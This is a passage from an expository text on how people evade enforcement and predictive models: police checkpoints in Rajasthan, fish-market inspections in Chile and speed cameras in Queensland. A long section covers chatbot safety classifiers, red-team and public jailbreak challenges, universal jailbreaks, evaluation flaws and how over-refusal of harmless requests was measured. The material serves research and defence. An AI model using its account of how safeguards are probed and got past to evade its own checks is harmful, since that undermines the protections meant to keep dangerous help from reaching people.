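With a smaller budget, an equal split may deter no one. If the police can work only 60% of nights, an equal split gives an expected fine of $30 on each road, and everyone keeps driving drunk. If they check road A on 45% of nights and road B on 15%, the 60 drivers who prefer road A will stay sober if switching costs them more than $25. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, reach a similar result for inspectors covering two markets, who should divide their capacity equally if they have enough and concentrate on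 one market if they have little. In their model, a vendor decides separately whether to sell at each market, so a sale prevented at one doesn't move to the other.

### The trial in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Drivers there had almost no experience of alcohol checks. Surveyors saw a checkpoint on only seven of 925 night visits to areas without the programme.

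The police chief at each station ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then assigned 75 stations to hold every checkpoint at the top-ranked place and 72 to move their checkpoints at random among all three. The other 76 carried on as before. Officers ran the checkpoints from 7 to 10 p.m., one to three times a week, for between one and three months. A driver they caught lost the use of his vehicle and usually paid a fine of about $50.

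The table compares accidents and deaths at night with the average for stations in the control group. It covers the campaign and the 90 days after it.

| Checkpoints | Night accidents | Night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating | 35% fewer | 36% fewer |
| Fixed | 8% fewer | 22% fewer |

Fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect on accidents or deaths. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was significant for accidents (p = 0.013) but not for deaths (p = 0.487), so the trial doesn't establish that rotation saves more lives. The paper's abstract reports that rotating checkpoints reduced accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, but its main text gives these figures as averages for both kinds of checkpoint together.

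The effect was small in absolute terms. A typical station had about one night accident a month, and rotating checkpoints prevented roughly one every three months. The police also skipped many checkpoints. Surveyors went to 1,565 that the researchers had scheduled and found that only 63% took place, with about the same rate for both strategies.

### Where the drivers went

Police caught an average of about 1.3 drunk drivers per checkpoint over the whole trial. The number fell by about 0.1 each week at fixed checkpoints but hardly changed at rotating ones. Night accidents did not clearly fall, though they should have if drivers near the fixed checkpoints had been giving up drunk driving. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that many drivers were changing route.

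To test whether drivers had moved to the second-ranked road, the obvious alternative, the researchers asked every station to hold one checkpoint there in the week after the campaign. Stations with fixed checkpoints had never checked this road, so drivers who had moved to it should have been easy to catch. But these stations caught 32% fewer drunk drivers than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Stations with rotating checkpoints caught 63% fewer.

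Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model of how drivers learn. A driver who meets a checkpoint on the first road realises a campaign has begun and avoids other roads where he thinks police are likely. The model's estimates suggest that during a campaign, drivers expected a checkpoint on the second road on 12% of nights but on the third road on only 6%, so they soon tried the third road.

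Little direct evidence supports this last step. The traffic counts for the third road don't include stations with fixed checkpoints. Each earlier checkpoint elsewhere was associated with about 0.06 more drunk drivers caught on the third road, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The arrests and accidents together suggest that drivers avoided the fixed checkpoints, but the claim about where they went relies heavily on the model.

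Sober people seem to have avoided the checkpoints too. Only 2% to 3% of drivers were drunk, but where the police rotated two checks a week among different places, about a third fewer cars and motorcycles passed the top-ranked place than in the control group. Some of the sober drivers who stayed away may have had no licence or wanted to avoid the delay.

### When drivers already know the pattern

Banerjee and colleagues also used their model to find the best plan for 20 checkpoints over up to 120 days. For drivers who had never seen a campaign, as in Rajasthan, the best plan lasted 100 days and put 40% of the checkpoints on the main road. It cut simulated drunk driving by 67%.

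The best plan against drivers who already knew how such campaigns worked lasted only 20 days and put 90% of the checkpoints on the main road. It cut drunk driving by 97%. Most drunk drivers use the main road, so they quickly learn from the checkpoints there that a campaign has started. The other 10% of checkpoints are still necessary, because drivers who knew the other roads were unguarded would switch to them at once.

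This result differs from the two-road example, where concentrating on road A drove everyone to road B, mostly because of the penalty. In the example, a driver who values the trip at $40 would risk a 10% chance of a $100 fine on road B, but not a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that drivers dread a checkpoint far more than they value driving drunk, so even a small risk on the other roads is enough to deter them. But this estimate is very imprecise, and nobody has tried the short campaign. The simulations also assume that the police hold every checkpoint. When the researchers allowed for skipped ones, the 100-day plan cut drunk driving by only 25%.

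### Inspecting fish markets in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In 2015, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fish service to test ways of enforcing the ban. Vendors travel in groups between street markets and typically set up at each one twice a week. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

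Inspectors visited 83 of the 106 groups of vendors. They visited 39 on a predictable schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9 a.m., and 44 on days that the researchers varied from week to week. The researchers also assigned some groups one visit a week and others two. To measure illegal sales, they sent people posing as shoppers, mostly women in their forties, to try to buy hake.

| Inspections | Change in the chance that a stall sold hake, compared with uninspected markets |
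|---|---|
| Predictable | 6 percentage points lower |
| Unpredictable | 19 percentage points lower |
| Twice a week | 7 percentage points lower |
| Once a week | 16 percentage points lower |

Unpredictable visits worked better than predictable ones (p = 0.036). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found signs that vendors on a predictable schedule had moved their illegal sales. In the second half of the month, a given vendor was more likely to sell hake at markets and on weekdays where she had not met an inspector. However, the inspectors chose which of a group's markets to visit, so the visited and unvisited markets may have differed in other ways.

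The result for frequency is much weaker. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that frequent visits backfired, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28). They argue that vendors learn from each visit both that inspections are common, which discourages them from selling, and what inspectors overlook, which helps them sell safely. Sales at first fell by similar amounts in both groups, but by the end of the month the vendors with more visits were selling more. In the researchers' simulations, frequent inspections eventually worked better.

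### Hidden and "frozen" fish

Vendors also learned to get through inspections. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors were lenient about it. Many vendors admitted to people posing as shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without freezers were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake.

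By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were hiding it or passing it off as frozen, and after four visits almost all of them were. Inspections reduced sales of fresh hake on open display by 18 percentage points. Sales of hake in any form fell by only 13 points, and that drop was not statistically significant.

Random visits make it harder for vendors to avoid inspectors by choosing when to sell, but they are a poor defence against vendors who hide hake in a cooler, since that works on any day. To stop this, inspectors have to look in the cooler and treat frozen hake as illegal. Spammers who rewrite their messages evade filters in much the same way, because the disguise works whenever the filter checks it.

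The fish service also used letters, flyers and posters to ask shoppers not to buy hake in September, which gave vendors nothing to evade. In areas that received only this campaign, vendors were 13 percentage points less likely to sell hake in any form, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. None of them hid or froze the fish. *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, published by J-PAL, a research centre that supported the trial, concludes that infrequent, unpredictable inspections were the most cost-effective strategy. The government has since expanded the information campaign and made its inspections less predictable.

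### Speeding drivers who name someone else

There is little direct evidence on how offenders respond to tools that predict crime. Speed cameras offer a more recent comparison, though they automatically detect offences rather than predict them. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) studies Queensland, Australia, which raised its speeding fines in July 2022. For drivers 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, the state also raised the penalty from one demerit point to three. A driver who collects 12 points within three years can lose their licence.

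The notice goes to the car's owner, who can name somebody else as the driver. After some offences began to carry more points, more owners did so, but only for those offences and only when a mobile camera had caught the car. Fixed cameras photograph a car from the front, but mobile cameras sometimes photograph it from behind, so the driver may not be identifiable.

The pattern suggests that some owners lied about who was driving, even though a false declaration is a crime. Others may have named the real driver, because three points gave them more reason to correct the record than one. But honest corrections should also have become more common with fixed cameras, and Gauriot and Wisniewska found no such increase. The cameras still detected the cars of owners who lied, but the offences went on other people's records. A model trained on those records to predict dangerous driving would link these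 offences to the wrong drivers' histories.

The tougher penalties also reduced reoffending, as intended. Among drivers caught by fixed cameras at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, the share who reoffended fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%. Reoffending did not fall by a comparable amount where only the fine had risen.

### From places to people

The two trials are good evidence that a fixed pattern of enforcement loses much of its effect once offenders can learn it, but they don't show that prediction is useless. The rotating checkpoints in Rajasthan moved among the three places the police chief thought best, so the trial compared one predicted place with a random choice among three. Neither trial tested visits spread over every road or market, or places chosen by a statistical model.

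Changing a score is also different from moving to another road, and people may learn to do it more slowly. A driver in Rajasthan had a few roads to choose from and could see a checkpoint as he reached it. Someone scored by a model may have to change many features, at costs like those measured in Kenya, and may never find out whether the model flagged him. But a successful disguise may work everywhere, while a driver who finds one safe road has to keep using it.

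The case for random checks applies best to other systems when people can learn whom those systems select, as airline passengers can. Even then, the trials can't show how many random checks a system needs. They also don't measure the burden on innocent people, which matters more when a check is a body search than when it is a short roadside stop.

The trials show that arrest data can mislead a model trained on it. At Rajasthan's fixed checkpoints, arrests fell while accidents hardly changed. A model trained on arrests would have indicated that drunk driving was disappearing from those areas. Banerjee and colleagues also had accident records, which drivers could not change by avoiding the police, so they could see that it probably wasn't disappearing.

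## Classifiers that screen requests for dangerous help from chatbots

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a chemical weapon can reword a refused request and see within seconds whether the new version gets an answer. Each attempt takes almost no effort, whereas a driver in Rajasthan who avoided a checkpoint had to take a longer road home.

Companies train chatbots to refuse requests for dangerous help, but users can often get round this training. Some companies have therefore added separate classifiers that check conversations and block the dangerous ones. Nearly all conversations are harmless, so, as in airline screening, most of the people blocked by even a very accurate classifier would be innocent. They can take their questions to a competitor, but some will rephrase and try again first, so repeated attempts don't prove bad intent.

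Disguising a request can make the chatbot's answer less accurate, and so less useful to the evader. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how two kinds of disguise affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. It fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A novice can't easily tell whether the answer he gets is right.

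### Training data from a written list

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the classifiers of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The method starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list for chemical weapons forbids content about acquiring, producing and using the most tightly controlled chemicals. It permits ordinary chemistry, such as the properties of cleaning products, and many unrelated subjects. These include other crimes, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier looks only for chemical weapons.

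The researchers then use a language model without the usual safety training to write questions about each item on the list, with harmful and harmless answers. They translate and reword these examples, apply known ways of disguising requests, and add harmless questions collected by contractors. This method doesn't depend on real requests for help with weapons, and the researchers can cover a new danger by adding it to the list and generating more examples.

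Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers at a fixed rate of false positives and found that examples from the permitted part of the list improved attack detection by more than 40%. A classifier that confuses questions about cleaning products with questions about nerve gas needs a high threshold to stay within that rate, so it misses more attacks.

One classifier checks the user's request and another checks Claude's answer. The answer classifier produces a new score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. Users expect to read an answer as the chatbot writes it, so the classifier checks unfinished answers, even though finished ones would give it more evidence. In a test on 10,000 attacks, the system stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of cases.

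### Paying people to attack the prototype

A held-out test measures how well a classifier handles existing attacks. Red-teaming, in which a company pays or invites people to attack a system before others do, also shows how people respond to that classifier. It therefore samples from D(θ), the data that exist once model θ is in place, but only for the people who take part.

Sharma and colleagues recruited red-teamers through HackerOne, a company that runs red-teaming programmes. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. The researchers described the system's design to them and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of asking that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field.

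The researchers graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a model without safeguards. A language model listed the key points in those answers and checked how many of them the participant had obtained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from the model without safeguards. Participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed, which is more help than a real evader would get.

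None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. They estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This estimate relies partly on self-reported hours and may be too high.

The grader also gave many points to some long answers that weren't very useful, and had trouble distinguishing general knowledge from practical instructions. One report seemed to succeed on every question because a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. As with Gmail's attachment checks, testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

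### Whether partial success matters

The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog to the goal of a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice needs reliable help with many steps. They illustrate this with a process in which every step must succeed. A novice completes a step 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. Their most successful red-teamer got full detail on six of the ten questions. If he got half the detail on the rest, a novice with his answers would complete a step with a probability of

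0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

In a 50-step process, the novice's chance of success is about 8% with the unguarded model and 0.0002% with the guarded one. In a five-step process, the chances are 77% and 27%. Willison's objection is therefore much stronger for short processes. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the novice can't ask again after a failure, so the 50-step figure probably exaggerates the protection.

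### Why the prototype was unfit for use

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, and nearly all of those refusals were mistaken. Sharma and colleagues had prioritized resistance to attack when they designed the classifiers and set the thresholds. Red-teaming can't reveal mistaken refusals because it tests only harmful requests.

The prototype was also expensive to run. For the next version, the researchers trained classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and greatly expanded the list of permitted content. They then tried many pairs of thresholds, one for requests and one for answers, and kept only the pairs that met three limits on false positives:

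- at most 0.5 percentage points more refusals on real conversations with several turns
- at most 5% false positives on single questions from the same collection
- at most 5 percentage points more refusals on harmless questions designed to provoke them

From the remaining pairs, the researchers chose the one that stopped the most attacks. Suppose a strict pair stops 99% of attacks but raises the refusal rate in conversations with several turns by three percentage points, while a looser pair stops 95% and raises it by 0.4 points. The strict pair exceeds the first limit, so they would choose the looser one.

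Claude stopped 14% of synthetic attacks by itself and more than 95% with the new classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that the classifiers required 23.7% more computing power. They also tried instructing a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to act as a classifier without special training. Every version they tried stopped fewer attacks, refused more ordinary requests and used more computing power than the trained classifiers.

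Chemists face refusals much more often than the average user. Claude itself refused 3.6% of users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers' false positive rate was 26% on a set of very difficult chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% on an easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so a deployer can reduce them by paying for more computing.

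### The public test

The results so far came from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the 95% figure for the practical version came from attacks the researchers generated themselves.

Sharma and colleagues partly filled this gap by replaying some of the red-teamers' prompts against improved classifiers that covered the same subjects as the prototype. Fewer attacks succeeded, and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74% instead of 44%. But the red-teamers had written those prompts in response to the prototype, so the replay was more like a held-out test than fresh red-teaming. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not be fully representative.

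In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its classifiers that covered chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. For five days nobody got the chatbot to answer all eight questions. Four people did so in the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

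The share of attacks stopped can be misleading when people can keep trying. If each attack independently has a 4.4% chance of success, the rate in the synthetic test, someone who tries 50 different attacks on one question has an 89% chance that at least one works. A universal jailbreak is harder to find because it has to work on nearly every question, but whoever finds one can use it repeatedly. The time and effort needed for a first success are therefore more informative than the share of attacks stopped.

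### The 2026 successor

Checking requests and answers separately can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the whole exchange. This made the system harder to evade, but screening took 50% more computation.

To reduce the cost, they first had a smaller classifier check everything and pass about 10% of exchanges to a larger one. The smaller classifier costs about a third as much to run. If checking everything with the larger classifier costs 1, the combination costs

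0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43.

The smaller classifier accounts for more than three-quarters of this computation. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced it with a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the numbers Claude computes while writing. The probe takes almost no computation to run and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what it was.

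An exchange that the probe clears never reaches the larger classifier, so the probe needs a low threshold. The low threshold causes few wrong refusals because the system refuses only after the second check, which combines both scores. Combining the scores works well partly because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design for Google's Gemini models. The probe has two thresholds, and a language model that takes more compute to run handles the uncertain scores between them. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model.

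The table compares four of Anthropic's systems. A serious failure means that an attack got answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions. All the figures are Anthropic's own.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious failures found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
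| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe clearly uses the least compute, but the evidence that it is also the hardest to get past is weaker. If it had the same failure rate as the separate classifiers, red-teamers would find 3.7 serious failures on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but they are not, because one person makes many similar attempts. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards during the series.

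Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and found no universal jailbreak. The one serious failure took 30 hours to find. The only universal jailbreak against the classifier for the whole exchange took 100 hours, according to the person who found it. With so few successes, the ranking of the systems depends on which measure a deployer uses.

The refusal figure comes from a trial on real traffic in December 2025, in which the classifiers ran in the background. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is only about a third when measured from the 0.073% for separate classifiers in the table. The system with the probe refused slightly more than the two intermediate systems, so a deployer with plenty of computing power might not choose it.

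### Recent results from developers and the UK government

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides evidence from outside the companies. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested remained vulnerable. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that resistance varied widely, depending mainly on how much effort companies had put into their defences.

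These testers may have advantages over ordinary users. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, models with some safeguards removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that they could test others separately. The hours these testers need are therefore a poor estimate of how long an outsider would take.

The problem remained in 2026. In February, the AI Security Institute reported universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

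OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of jailbreaks for computer attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures measure refusals by the model itself, which OpenAI combines with separate classifiers and later checks of users' activity. The company also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, so that it doesn't have to refuse more requests from everyone else.

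A deployer can also make each false positive less harmful. According to Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5*, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead when classifiers detect a request about computer attacks. An honest programmer whose request is flagged gets a weaker answer, which is usually better than none. If answering a dangerous request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the system should refuse when the chance of danger is above about 0.1%. If a weaker answer does only a tenth as much harm to an honest user as a refusal, and gives an evader nothing dangerous, the threshold for switching models can fall to about 0.01%.

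Even so, frequent switching makes a model less useful. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that safety classifiers intervened in 5% of cases on one benchmark, down from 42%. Measures of resistance to attack changed little. He considered this a good trade if users could accept slightly less protection.

### How far a red-team result reaches

A red-team result applies only to the people who took part, the time they had and the rewards on offer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants represent only some of the possible attackers, and that people might find stronger attacks if they were paid more. In Anthropic's later work, for example, participants in a paid programme found no universal jailbreak against the system with a smaller and a larger classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme did,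 with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic replies that its public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the test, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. An Anthropic risk report lists after-the-fact monitoring, access controls, rewards for reporting faults and rapid response as protections separate from the classifiers.

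Monitoring users and updating the classifiers works best against an evader who needs many attempts or many answers. Someone who spends 30 hours trying to get past the classifiers will probably trigger them often, and a project that takes months gives the company time to notice him. Monitoring is less useful against someone who already has a working method from someone else, because his first request may not trigger the classifiers. An update can block his further questions, but he keeps any answer he has already received.

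The reply also depends on the company running the model. Anthropic can update the classifiers around Claude because users reach it through Anthropic's systems or those of its partners. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can run a copy without the classifiers. The developer can't monitor those conversations or update the copy. Transformer reports that AISI considers such models particularly hard to protect against misuse.

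## Choosing a model when people will respond to it

Before choosing a model, a deployer needs to know what the people judged by the model want, what they can change, and how soon they find out whether a change worked. The table compares the seven cases on these points and on the consequences of each kind of error.

| Case | What the person wants | Cost of changing features | When the person learns the result | Cost of a false negative | Cost of a false positive |
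|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music recommender | A correct prediction | A few clicks | Within seconds | A song she would have liked goes unplayed | A skipped song |
| Phone-based credit score | A loan, whether or not she will repay it | Low for texts, higher for calls | At each application | An unpaid loan | A reliable borrower goes without |
| Spam filter | Delivery | Low for added words, high for the product's name | When a test email arrives or doesn't | An unwanted email | A lost genuine email |
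| Malware detector | Delivery | Close to zero for bytes that don't affect the program | At once with a copy of the model, perhaps never without one | An infected device | A blocked file |
| Passenger screening | No thorough search | Past flights can't change, but a group can send someone else | After each test flight | Possibly an attack | A search of an innocent traveller |
| Police checkpoint | A road without police | A longer journey | On reaching the checkpoint | Possibly an accident | A delay for a sober driver |
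| Chatbot classifier | A dangerous answer | Almost no effort, but the answer may get worse | Within seconds | Possibly help with a weapon | A refused question |

A deployer can't predict how much evasion to expect just from knowing that interests are opposed. A malware author with a copy of the detector can test thousands of files in the time a terrorist group needs for one flight. Evasion spreads fastest when changes are easy to make and results come quickly. How much that matters depends on the factors in the last two columns.

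### How the better model becomes the worse one

Suppose a bank is choosing between two fraud detectors with the same number of false positives. Out of 100 fraudulent payments in the held-out data, model A catches 95 and model B catches 80. But for 80 of its 95, A relies on features that a fraudster can easily change, such as the time of a payment. B relies on features that are hard for him to change, such as the card owner's earlier spending.

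Write q for the share of the fraudsters behind those 80 payments who adapt. Model A then catches

95 − 80q

payments, while B still catches 80. B is better once 80q is more than 15, which means once q is above about 19%.

| Share who adapt (q) | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | 80 |
| 10% | 87 | 80 |
| 19% | 80 | 80 |
| 50% | 55 | 80 |
| 100% | 15 | 80 |

A held-out test measures only the top row. The bank can't know q in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. If it thinks the chances are equal that nobody will adapt or that half will, the average q is 25%. A would then catch 75 payments on average, so B is the better choice.

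Sometimes the bank doesn't need to estimate q. If only ten of A's 95 catches depended on features that fraudsters can easily change, A would still catch 85 after every fraudster had adapted, and the bank would have been right to choose by the held-out test. The bank could also run both models and stop any payment that either one flags. This would catch at least as much fraud as either model alone, but it could produce up to twice as many false positives.

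For a music service, q is the share of listeners who turn a correct prediction about themselves into a wrong one. Hardly anyone has a reason to do that, so q is close to zero and the service can choose the right model by held-out accuracy. This measure may underrate a model that listeners can easily correct, but a wrong choice leads to only a few more skipped songs. Sellers who create fake profiles are the exception, and the service needs to treat them as the bank treats fraudsters.

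### Dropping features can help an evader

Developers often drop features that add little to a model's accuracy. The smaller model needs less computation and is less likely to memorise chance patterns in its training data. Suppose "money" and "cash" mostly appear in the same spam emails. If a filter already counts "money", counting "cash" too barely improves its accuracy on past data, so the developer drops "cash". A spammer can then make the same sales pitch using "cash" instead of "money", and the filter won't count the new word.

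*Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) examines evasion by substitution. A spammer can replace a word with a synonym or misspell it, for example by writing "claerance" for "clearance". Similarly, Unix operating systems have several commands that do the same job, so if a detector looks for only one of them, someone writing a malicious script can use another.

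Earlier models of evasion, including Lowd and Meek's, use a cost function that counts every word a spammer removes and every word he adds. Replacing "money" with "cash" then counts as two changes, although it hardly affects his message. Li and Vorobeychik gave swaps between similar words a lower weight and found that evasion became much easier. A deployer who uses the older cost function will therefore underestimate how many spammers can evade the filter.

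They tested what this means for choosing features on two collections of email and one of internet advertisements. For the larger email collection, from the energy company Enron, they trained four kinds of classifier on between 5 and 1,000 words, choosing those whose frequency differed most between spam and genuine mail. They then simulated a spammer who looked for the smallest change that would get each message through, and measured the classifiers' errors on the altered messages.

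Without evasion, the error typically stopped falling after a certain number of words, and a developer would normally stop adding words there. With evasion, the best number of words was higher. When spam made up a large share of the mail, evasion could cause most of the errors. Textbooks usually attribute a model's errors to its being too simple or fitting its training data too closely. Li and Vorobeychik add evasion as another source, and dropping features can increase errors from evasion even while reducing overfitting.

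One remedy is to treat words that can replace each other as a single feature. If the filter checks for "money or cash", swapping one for the other doesn't help the spammer. This worked well on the Enron emails, where it often beat Brückner and Scheffer's filters, but relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. It protects only against substitutes the developer has thought of.

Their other remedy chooses the filter's weights by predicting how spammers will respond to them. It did best on all three collections, and it kept more features when the simulated spammer could send more test messages. But in the main comparison the spammer could send only five or ten, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer sent thousands. The simulated spammer also used the kind of attack the method was designed to handle.

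Adding features can make a classifier easier or harder to evade, depending on how the evader can change the input. elShehaby and Matrawy found that extra features made network detectors easier to attack, because their attacker could change every feature a little. But a spammer who swaps words looks for replacements that the filter ignores, so dropping features gives him more to choose from. Before adding or dropping a feature, a deployer should work out how the evader could exploit the change.

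### When a wider choice of models makes things worse

If a deployer has plenty of data and nobody responds to the model, a more expressive model class can't do worse than a smaller one it contains, because every model in the smaller class is still available. *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* (Handina and Mazumdar, 2024) examines whether this still holds when people respond. The paper assumes unlimited data, so overfitting doesn't affect its results.

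An example based on one of theirs shows how a wider choice can do harm. Suppose a music service predicts whether people will like a song. It is wrong 20% of the time if it uses only their listening history, and 10% of the time if it also uses their location. Users dislike being tracked. If the service uses their location, they respond by feeding it random behaviour, until half its data is noise. It is wrong about half of the noise, so its error rate is

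0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%.

The service would do better without location data, at 20%. The same is true whenever more than a quarter of the data would turn into noise.

These users want the service to ignore their location, not to make wrong recommendations. Both sides would be better off if the service ignored it, but a promise to do so may not be enough. Once users behave honestly, the service can cut its error rate from 20% to 10% by breaking the promise and using their location. Users can foresee this, so they keep sending noise. If the service stops collecting location data, it can't break its promise, and users have no reason to mislead it.

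Handina and Mazumdar prove a general version of this for games in which both sides choose at the same time. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Under certain mathematical conditions, the game has only one equilibrium. If another pair of choices would be better for the deployer and no worse for the other side, the deployer can restrict its model class in a way that gives it a better equilibrium.

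The theorem proves only that such a restriction exists. Most restrictions may be useless or harmful, and the method in the proof requires the deployer to know what the people responding to the model want. In the example, the service gains because it stops using the one feature that users object to. If it stopped using listening history instead, it would lose useful data and users would still send noise.

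The result doesn't apply when interests are purely opposed, so that every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Handina and Mazumdar show that in this case a larger model class never makes the deployer worse off at equilibrium. Few of the evaders in these cases are opposed to the deployer this strictly. A spammer wants his advertisement to arrive, but he gains nothing when the filter loses a genuine email, even though the deployer is worse off.

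A wider choice is also harmless when the deployer commits first and correctly anticipates the response. In the example, a service that can bind itself to a rule before users respond can pick the rule that ignores location, since the larger class includes it too. But the deployer still has to anticipate the response. The lender who scored applicants on texts and calls could only gain from using texts if it allowed for the changes applicants would make.

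People can also move first, leaving the deployer to fit its model to the data they produce, as when attackers poison the training data or users organise to influence it. Handina and Mazumdar constructed a case in which a model with an extra term fits better than a simpler one for any given distortion of the data, yet ends up with a larger error because the extra term changes which distortion benefits those people most.

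Simpler models are only sometimes safer. Dropping a feature that people object to can help, and a small network resisted gradient attacks better than deeper ones. But filters that used fewer words were easier to evade, and a deployer who chooses a model before people respond, and predicts their response correctly, does no worse by having more models to choose from.

### Naming the evader and estimating costs

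These results suggest that a deployer should start choosing a model by listing everyone who would gain from a wrong prediction, how much they would gain, and how they would find out whether an attempt had worked. The list should include people whom the model doesn't judge directly, such as a seller who plants fake profiles to change what other customers see. If nobody on the list would gain much, the deployer can choose by held-out accuracy alone.

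The bank's main evader is a thief with a stolen card, who learns within seconds whether a payment has gone through. A gang with many cards can test the detector with small purchases before attempting a large one. Researchers disagree about how sophisticated real attackers are, so the bank should expect at least the simple tricks that criminals already use.

Next, the deployer estimates how hard each feature would be to change, including by substitution. The thief can easily change when he makes a payment. He can make it smaller, but then he steals less. He can't change what the card's owner bought last year. The Kenyan study suggests that even rough estimates of this difficulty can help.

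The bank can then measure how much each candidate relies on features that thieves can easily change. It takes the fraudulent payments in its past data, replaces those features with values typical of honest payments, and runs the models again. In the example, A would catch only 15 of the 100 and B would still catch 80. This test takes little effort and needs no estimate of q. It underestimates how much fraud the models would catch, because not every thief will work out what to change.

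### Testing each model against attacks made for it

The bank should also test each candidate against evaders who respond to it. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) measures what it calls adversarial risk. Leaving out a penalty for overly complicated models, this is

errors on harmless items as they are + errors on harmful items after evaders have responded to the model.

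Only the second term differs from an ordinary test. It depends on the model, so the bank has to create new attacks for each candidate. Suppose it collects 40 payments that got past its old detector because thieves had changed their timing. A new model that ignores timing might catch all 40. But thieves facing it would change something else, so the bank would have tested it against an attack that nobody would use.

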